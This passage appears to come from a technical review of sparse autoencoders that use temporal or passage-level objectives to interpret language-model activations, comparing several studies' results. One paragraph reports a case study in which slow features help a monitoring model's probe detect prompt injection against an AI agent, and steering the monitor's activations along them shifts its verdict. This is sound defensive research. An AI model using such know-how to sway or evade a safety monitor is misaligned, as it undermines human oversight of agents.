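| Persistent SAE, slowest first | 73% | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.83 |

The slowest 0.5% of the Persistent SAE's features, about 82 in all, do nearly as well as the whole dictionary. Luo and colleagues found these features without subject labels, so the persistence rate is a practical guide to finding them. Learning the rates after training the SAE doesn't produce such a group, so the features and their rates need to be learned together.

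Plain averaging gives the best result with all features, 0.91, although it ruins reconstruction. Neighbouring tokens usually share a subject, so combining their features makes the subject easier to identify. This makes any dictionary with a memory harder to interpret. If a probe finds the subject in the Persistent SAE's state, the information may come from earlier tokens and no longer be in the language model's current activation.

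The Temporal SAE avoids this ambiguity because it encodes each token separately. When Bhalla and colleagues joined four unrelated texts, the SAE's most active features usually changed at the boundaries, but some stayed active in later texts. The SAE carries no information from one token to the next, so this leakage must come from the language model's activations.

The learned rates also imply surprisingly short memory. Among the slow features that Luo and colleagues list as examples, the highest rate is 0.70 on Pythia and 0.92 on Gemma, which means a state loses half its value in about two and eight tokens, respectively. Such features can follow a subject through a long passage only by firing repeatedly. Luo and colleagues also present a case study on prompt injection, in which hidden instructions are meant to hijack an AI agent. Hundreds of tokens after the injection, the slow features'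 states still gave a monitoring model's probe a clearer sign of the attack than other representations did, and changing the monitor's activations along these features shifted its verdict. Over that distance, repeated firing is again a more likely explanation than stored memory, at least for features with rates like those in the examples.

A single slow feature is also less informative than a group of related ones. For each feature, Luo and colleagues identified the eight others that most often fired near it. These eight were more active when a new document continued the previous subject than when the subject changed, and the difference was larger than for the feature itself. Information about the subject is therefore spread over groups of related features, so a person would need to read several of them together.

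### Choosing slow features in advance or learning them

Bhalla and colleagues reserve 20% of the dictionary for high-level features. The Persistent SAE's learned rates suggest that the right share depends on the model. On Pythia-160M, the median rate was about 0.14 whatever the starting values, and only about 5% of features had rates above 0.45. On Pythia-12B, the median was 0.34. When all features had to share one rate, it settled at about 0.04, so the few slow features would have been lost.

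Learning the rates also ranks features more finely than dividing them into two blocks. In the subject test, choosing the Persistent SAE's slowest features first worked much better than choosing the Temporal SAE's high-level features first. But the high-level features were chosen in random order. Ranking them by how steadily they fire would also need no labels and would make the comparison fairer.

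A second comparison has a similar problem. Luo and colleagues joined four sentences on different subjects and measured how much more similar the features were within a sentence than between sentences. The difference was 0.57 for the states of the Persistent SAE's slow features, but only 0.03 for the same features' momentary activations. For the Temporal SAE's high-level features, it was 0.14. This is a single example, but it suggests that the Persistent SAE's advantage comes from accumulating activations over time, and that the Temporal SAE's contrastive loss does more to make features consistent at individual tokens. Averaging the Temporal SAE's features over time would show whether the two approaches can be combined.

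A Persistent SAE learns how fast each feature fades, but it still assumes that this rate stays constant, even when the text changes subject abruptly. Temporal Feature Analysis is more flexible here because its attention layer can stop using the previous subject as soon as the new one begins. However, its code is dense, which makes it much harder to read feature by feature.

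## Encoding whole passages and predicting neighbouring ones

When a probe could use the whole dictionary, an ordinary SAE's features, averaged over recent tokens, identified the subject of a text better than the features of Luo and colleagues' Persistent SAE did. Some of the gains credited to temporal objectives may therefore come from using more text at once. Training an SAE on longer stretches of text without changing its objective could test this.

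### Averaging over a turn

Der and colleagues do this for conversations with a chatbot. They take the activations $x_t$ at all the tokens of a turn $T$, which is one message from the user or the chatbot, and compute their average:

$$\bar x = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{t \in T} x_t .$$

They then train a BatchTopK SAE to reconstruct $\bar x$. The average has as many coordinates as a single activation, so the SAE needs no changes. The language model is Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, and each SAE has 32,768 features. On average, 128 features are active per turn in the turn-averaged SAE, and 128 per token in the ordinary SAE they compare it with.

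This method makes almost no use of temporal order. Shuffling the activations within a turn leaves their average unchanged, and the loss treats each turn as a separate sample. The SAE benefits only from the grouping of tokens into turns.

Averaging activations over a turn nevertheless changes which features are most useful for an SAE to learn. Suppose a turn has 100 tokens. Its cheerful tone adds 1 to the activation along one direction at every token, and a rare chemical name adds 20 along another direction at a single token. Leaving out the tone adds 100 to a per-token SAE's squared error over the turn, and leaving out the name adds 400. In the average, the tone still has a strength of 1 but the name has only 0.2, so leaving them out adds 1 and 0.04 to the squared error. Representing the name therefore reduces the per-token SAE's error four times as much as representing the tone, but for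 the turn-averaged SAE the tone matters 25 times as much as the name.

In one example, the chatbot wrongly states that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The turn-averaged SAE had an active feature described as "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles". The per-token SAE's features covered digits and arithmetic but not the mistake. Der and colleagues picked this example by hand for its contrast, so it doesn't show how common the difference is.

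### Fuller descriptions that identify fewer texts

For a broader comparison, they used 2,000 turns that the SAEs had not seen. They ranked the per-token features either by summed activation over the turn or by highest activation at any token, and kept the top 128. They also tested a "nested" SAE, which learns to reconstruct both individual tokens and averages.

To measure coverage, Claude wrote a summary of each turn with 24 fields, such as topic, tone and certainty. A language-model judge saw the summary and two lists of feature descriptions, and chose the list that described the turn more completely. In another version, it ranked all five lists at once. A third measure, which used no judge, was the similarity between the descriptions and the summary fields in a text-embedding model. To measure discrimination, the judge saw one list and ten texts, and had to pick the text the list came from.

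| Features | Coverage comparisons won | Average rank among five | Similarity to summary | Right text picked from ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 87.9% | 2.03 | 0.663 | 73.9% |
| Per-token, highest activation | 67.0% | 2.47 | 0.617 | 95.0% |
| Per-token, summed | 60.2% | 2.36 | 0.647 | 87.0% |
| Nested, summed | 31.5% | 3.36 | 0.658 | 70.6% |
| Nested, highest activation | 3.4% | 4.79 | 0.640 | 57.3% |

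Averaging explains why the turn-averaged features do better on coverage but worse at picking out the text. A rare chemical name can identify one text among ten almost by itself, but it gives little information about most of the 24 fields. A cheerful tone fills a field, but several of the ten texts may be cheerful. The choice of ranking rule for per-token features has a similar effect. In the example above, ranking by highest activation puts the name first (20 against 1), while ranking by sum puts the tone first (100 against 20). Features ranked by sum accordingly do worse at picking out the text than features ranked by highest activation.

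The 87.9% win rate overstates the advantage because it averages over four opponents, two of which are the weak nested lists. The turn-averaged features won 79.7% of comparisons against the per-token features with the highest activation. When the judge ranked all five lists, it put the turn-averaged features first 44% of the time.

The result also depends on how researchers prompt the judge. In a separate check, the judge chose the turn-averaged features in 83.1% of comparisons, but in only 49.1% when the researchers supplied the start of its answer, a common way to enforce a format. A smaller judge chose them in 82.7% of comparisons with this technique and 62.7% without it. Der and colleagues conclude that the setting that produced the 49.1% figure is unreliable. The embedding measure supports their conclusion because it also ranks turn-averaged features first, though by only 0.016 over summed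 per-token features.

All these coverage measures rely on Claude's descriptions of the features. Claude saw whole turns for turn-averaged features, but turns with individual tokens marked for per-token features. The summaries describe properties of whole turns, and Claude had instructions not to quote or paraphrase the text, which left little room for distinctive words. Turn-averaged features therefore give a better overview of a turn, but the comparison doesn't show that each feature is easier to understand.

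### Two targets for the same passage

Der and colleagues changed the amount of text that an SAE encodes. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang and colleagues also changed what it predicts, which makes their study the closest to a controlled test of whether time matters. They took neighbouring chunks $A$ and $B$ from the same document, each between 32 and 512 tokens long, and ran the language model Qwen3.5-9B-Base on each chunk separately, so the activations for one chunk contain no information carried over from the other. This removes a weakness of the Temporal SAE, whose neighbouring activations come from almost the same preceding text.

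Let $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ be the average activations of the two chunks, and let $\hat y(\mu)$ be the SAE's output when it encodes $\mu$. Apart from a scaling constant and a term that revives inactive features, the losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Mean}} = \|\hat y(\mu_A) - \mu_A\|^2,$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cross}} = \tfrac12\Big(\|\hat y(\mu_A) - \mu_B\|^2 + \|\hat y(\mu_B) - \mu_A\|^2\Big).$$

Mean-Chunk reconstructs the passage it encodes. Cross-Chunk predicts the neighbouring passage. It counts as a temporal objective because shuffling the chunks would change its loss, but it uses only closeness in time, since it predicts backwards as well as forwards. Joint-Chunk combines the two targets.

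Wang and colleagues compared these SAEs with a BatchTopK SAE and a version of the Temporal SAE. All had 65,536 features and were trained on the same billion tokens. The difference between BatchTopK and Mean-Chunk shows the effect of pooling, and the difference between Mean-Chunk and Cross-Chunk shows what prediction adds. The token-level and chunk-level SAEs aren't perfectly matched, because the limit of 128 active features applies per token in one group and per chunk in the other. A billion tokens also yield only about five million chunks, so the chunk-level SAEs had far fewer training samples.

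The two chunk-level targets favour different features. Suppose chunk averages have a variance of 10 along both a topic direction and a formatting direction, and the correlation between neighbouring chunks is 0.9 for topic and 0.1 for formatting. Representing either one can reduce Mean-Chunk's squared error by up to 10 units. For Cross-Chunk, the best linear prediction of a neighbour reduces squared error by the variance times the squared correlation, which is 8.1 units for topic and 0.1 for formatting, so representing topic can reduce the error 81 times as much.

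Slow feature analysis also maximises the correlation between neighbours. Cross-Chunk applies a similar criterion to whole passages but gives more weight to directions with large variance.

Neighbouring passages are fairly predictable from each other. A dense network given one chunk's average explained 68% of the variance in the neighbour's average. Joint-Chunk explained 67% with its sparse features, so requiring sparsity reduced predictive accuracy very little.

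### What pooling explains and what prediction adds

Pooling produces the largest improvement in the kind of features learned. Wang and colleagues drew 1,000 features at random from each dictionary and, for each feature, showed a language-model judge ten texts from different documents that strongly activated it. A feature counted as high-level if at least six of the texts shared one meaning or function and no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, could explain the pattern.

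By this test, 34.8% of Mean-Chunk's features were high-level, compared with 17.2% for BatchTopK and 16.8% for the Temporal SAE. With 1,000 features each, sampling error is only two or three percentage points. Reconstructing averages doubled the share without any temporal target, while the Temporal SAE's contrastive loss didn't raise it. Adding prediction didn't raise it either, since Joint-Chunk dictionaries that put more weight on the neighbouring passage scored between 29.5% and 34.4%.

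Prediction does help capture a document's subject. Wang and colleagues encoded 2,048 scientific papers from eight fields and looked at the ten papers nearest to each one. The table shows how many of the ten shared that paper's field, and how often a later paper's field matched the most common field among its nearest earlier papers.

| Dictionary | Neighbours from the same field | Later papers classified correctly |
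|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 66.7% | 74.5% |
| Temporal SAE | 67.8% | 74.4% |
| Mean-Chunk | 66.6% | 73.6% |
| Cross-Chunk | 70.6% | 77.4% |

Training on averages doesn't help here, since Mean-Chunk does no better than BatchTopK, but predicting the neighbouring passage adds about four points. The gain varies by field, with Cross-Chunk leading by 9.7 points in quantitative biology but trailing the token-level SAEs in economics and mathematics. Cross-Chunk's features also gave the highest accuracy of any dictionary, 82.9%, when Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on them and tested it on papers from later years.

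The difference in document retrieval is larger but harder to interpret. Given one passage, the task was to find another from the same document among 749 candidates of equal length. The two passages had few words in common. Cross-Chunk ranked the right passage in its top five in 77.0% of cases, and the Temporal SAE, the better of the token-level dictionaries, did so in 64.1%. Guessing would succeed in 0.7%. But Cross-Chunk's training task relates passages from the same document, so its features, like the Temporal SAE's, may partly reflect style or formatting instead of the subject. The papers in the table are separate documents, so the results on them are better evidence that Cross-Chunk's features track the subject.

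The method of combining token-level features also affects such comparisons. *Latent Terms* (2026), a study of retrieval models, found that summing SAE features over tokens worked slightly better than taking each feature's highest value. Wang and colleagues averaged the token-level features, which gives the same cosine similarities as summing them, so this choice probably didn't put the token-level SAEs at a disadvantage.

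Cross-Chunk also had the highest persistence, which measures how much more often a feature fires in both of two neighbouring chunks than in both of two chunks from different documents. Its loss encourages persistence, so this result mainly confirms that the training worked. Less predictably, its activity was spread much more evenly over its features, with an evenness score of 32.5%, more than five times BatchTopK's.

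### Closeness in time or a shared document

Even the gains from prediction may have little to do with time. Cross-Chunk always predicts a neighbouring passage, and Wang and colleagues didn't train a version that predicts a distant passage from the same document, or a passage on the same subject from another document. Pairing related passages might be enough to produce the gains. The Temporal SAE results also suggest this, since Bhalla and colleagues found almost no change in topic accuracy when they replaced the adjacent token with a random earlier one.

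The comparison may also underestimate the original Temporal SAE, which drew its decoys from many texts. Wang and colleagues seem to have trained their version on batches of whole chunks, so its decoys would include other tokens from the anchor's own chunk. A steady topic feature has similar values on those decoys and on the true partner, so it can't be used to separate them.

The loss in this version also uses a temperature of 0.1, which magnifies the problem. If decoys from the same chunk have a similarity of 0.9 to the anchor and decoys from other texts have a similarity of 0.1, the loss pushes each same-chunk decoy away about 3,000 times ($e^8$) as strongly as each decoy from another text. This could make topic features vary within a passage, when the Temporal SAE is meant to keep them consistent. It may be one reason its share of high-level features was no larger than BatchTopK's.

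### Reasoning without the usual words

Passage-level features might also detect a line of reasoning that has no typical vocabulary. Wang and colleagues tested five kinds of reasoning, including planning, induction and backtracking (revising an earlier choice). For each kind, they selected one feature per dictionary and set its threshold so that it fired on at most 5% of ordinary documents. A language model then produced two versions of the test passages, one that kept the reasoning without the cue words and one that kept the cue words without the reasoning.

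Mean-Chunk's feature detected 66% of the backtracking passages without cue words, while BatchTopK and the Temporal SAE each detected fewer than 5%. Mean-Chunk has no temporal target, so prediction can't explain its success. When the cue words were left in, the Temporal SAE had the highest detection rate.

The rewriting put the token-level SAEs at a disadvantage. Wang and colleagues removed the words on which those SAEs' features had fired, and deliberately kept those words in the passages without reasoning. They chose no comparable obstacles for the chunk-level features. They defend the design because someone searching for reasoning would also want to find passages without such words. The test is therefore relevant, but the size of the gap between the two kinds of features is partly due to its design.

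Their combined score averages the share of cue-free passages detected and the share of cue-only passages rejected. BatchTopK scored 46.6%, the Temporal SAE 25.9%, and three Joint-Chunk dictionaries between 59.2% and 64.0%. A feature that never fires would score 50%, because it would miss every cue-free passage and reject every cue-only one. The chunk-level features are therefore better, but still far from reliable detectors of reasoning.

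Some of the difference also comes from pooling at test time rather than from what the features represent. Wang and colleagues averaged the token-level features over chunks of 128 tokens and set new thresholds. BatchTopK's detection rate for the original backtracking passages then fell by 31 percentage points, but its rate of correctly rejecting passages that contained only the cue words rose by 24 points. The Temporal SAE's results changed by at most five points.

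### Judges that look for whole-passage meanings

Wang and colleagues also adapted the autointerp test to whole texts of 128 tokens. The judge sees four texts that activate a feature and four that don't, and selects those that fit its description. If $r^+$ is the share of activating texts it selects and $r^-$ the share of the others it rejects, the feature's score is

$$I = \frac{2\,r^+ r^-}{r^+ + r^-} .$$

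InterpScore is the average score over 1,000 features, multiplied by 100. A description vague enough to fit every text scores zero, because $r^-$ is then zero. Wang and colleagues report that Cross-Chunk's features have more readable explanations than BatchTopK's or the Temporal SAE's.

However, the language model that writes the descriptions is told to name a topic, style or purpose and not to look for a word that triggers the feature. A feature that fires on every comma could therefore never be described correctly, although a person would understand it immediately. InterpScore measures whether features describe passages. It can't show that passage-level features are more readable in general, and it isn't comparable with the ordinary autointerp scores, on which the Temporal SAE had no advantage.

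The steering test has the same bias, because it asks whether a feature moves the model's text towards a description of this kind. Wang and colleagues added each feature's direction at every token, tried several strengths and kept the best result. With ratings from 0 to 100 for movement towards the concept ($C$) and for preserved coherence ($H$), the score is

$$s = C\Big(0.7 + 0.3\,\frac{H}{100}\Big).$$

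Unchanged text scores 50, while unusable text completely dominated by the concept scores 70, so a strong effect can raise the score even when it ruins the writing.

Mean-Chunk had the highest average steering score, ahead of the token-level SAEs and Cross-Chunk. This makes sense because Mean-Chunk's features describe passage averages, and adding a direction at every token shifts a passage's average by exactly that direction. This advantage doesn't require predicting a neighbouring passage either.

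### Recovering the detail

An SAE trained only on averages is of little use for individual tokens. When Der and colleagues applied the turn-averaged SAE to single-token activations, its squared error was 1.80 times the activations' average squared length. On the same scale, the per-token SAE had an error of 0.16, and an SAE that always returned zero would have an error of 1.

Their nested SAE tries to keep both levels. All its features together reconstruct each token, while a reserved half must also reconstruct the turn's average:

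$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \|x_t - \hat x_t\|^2 + \|\bar x - \hat{\bar x}_{\text{inner}}\|^2 .$$

This worked well for reconstruction, with errors of 0.17 for tokens and 0.12 for averages, compared with 0.10 for the SAE trained on averages alone. But the judge preferred the other SAEs' descriptions of turns. This may be because Der and colleagues encoded the turns token by token in this test, although the reserved features had learned to reconstruct averages.

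Losing token detail matters most when someone wants to trace how a model arrived at its answer. Der and colleagues built attribution graphs, which estimate how strongly each feature influences later features and the output. For a conversation with 10 turns and 250 tokens, features from four layers give about 128,000 possible nodes at the token level and about 5,000 at the turn level, which makes the turn-level graph much easier to read. But turn-averaged features accounted for less of the model's computation than per-token features did, and their estimated influences agreed less well with the effects of interventions. The nested SAE accounted for the most computation, which suggests that a graph of turns can be readable and still keep the detail within each turn.

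Another approach is to capture what is new in a passage. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) encodes one step of a model's reasoning together with the steps before it. Its decoder also receives the earlier steps, so the sparse features need to supply only what the current step adds. Cross-Chunk does the reverse and captures what a passage shares with its neighbour. For a step in a genetics problem, Cross-Chunk would favour a feature for "genetics", whereas the step-level SAE would favour one for a move such as ruling out a hypothesis.
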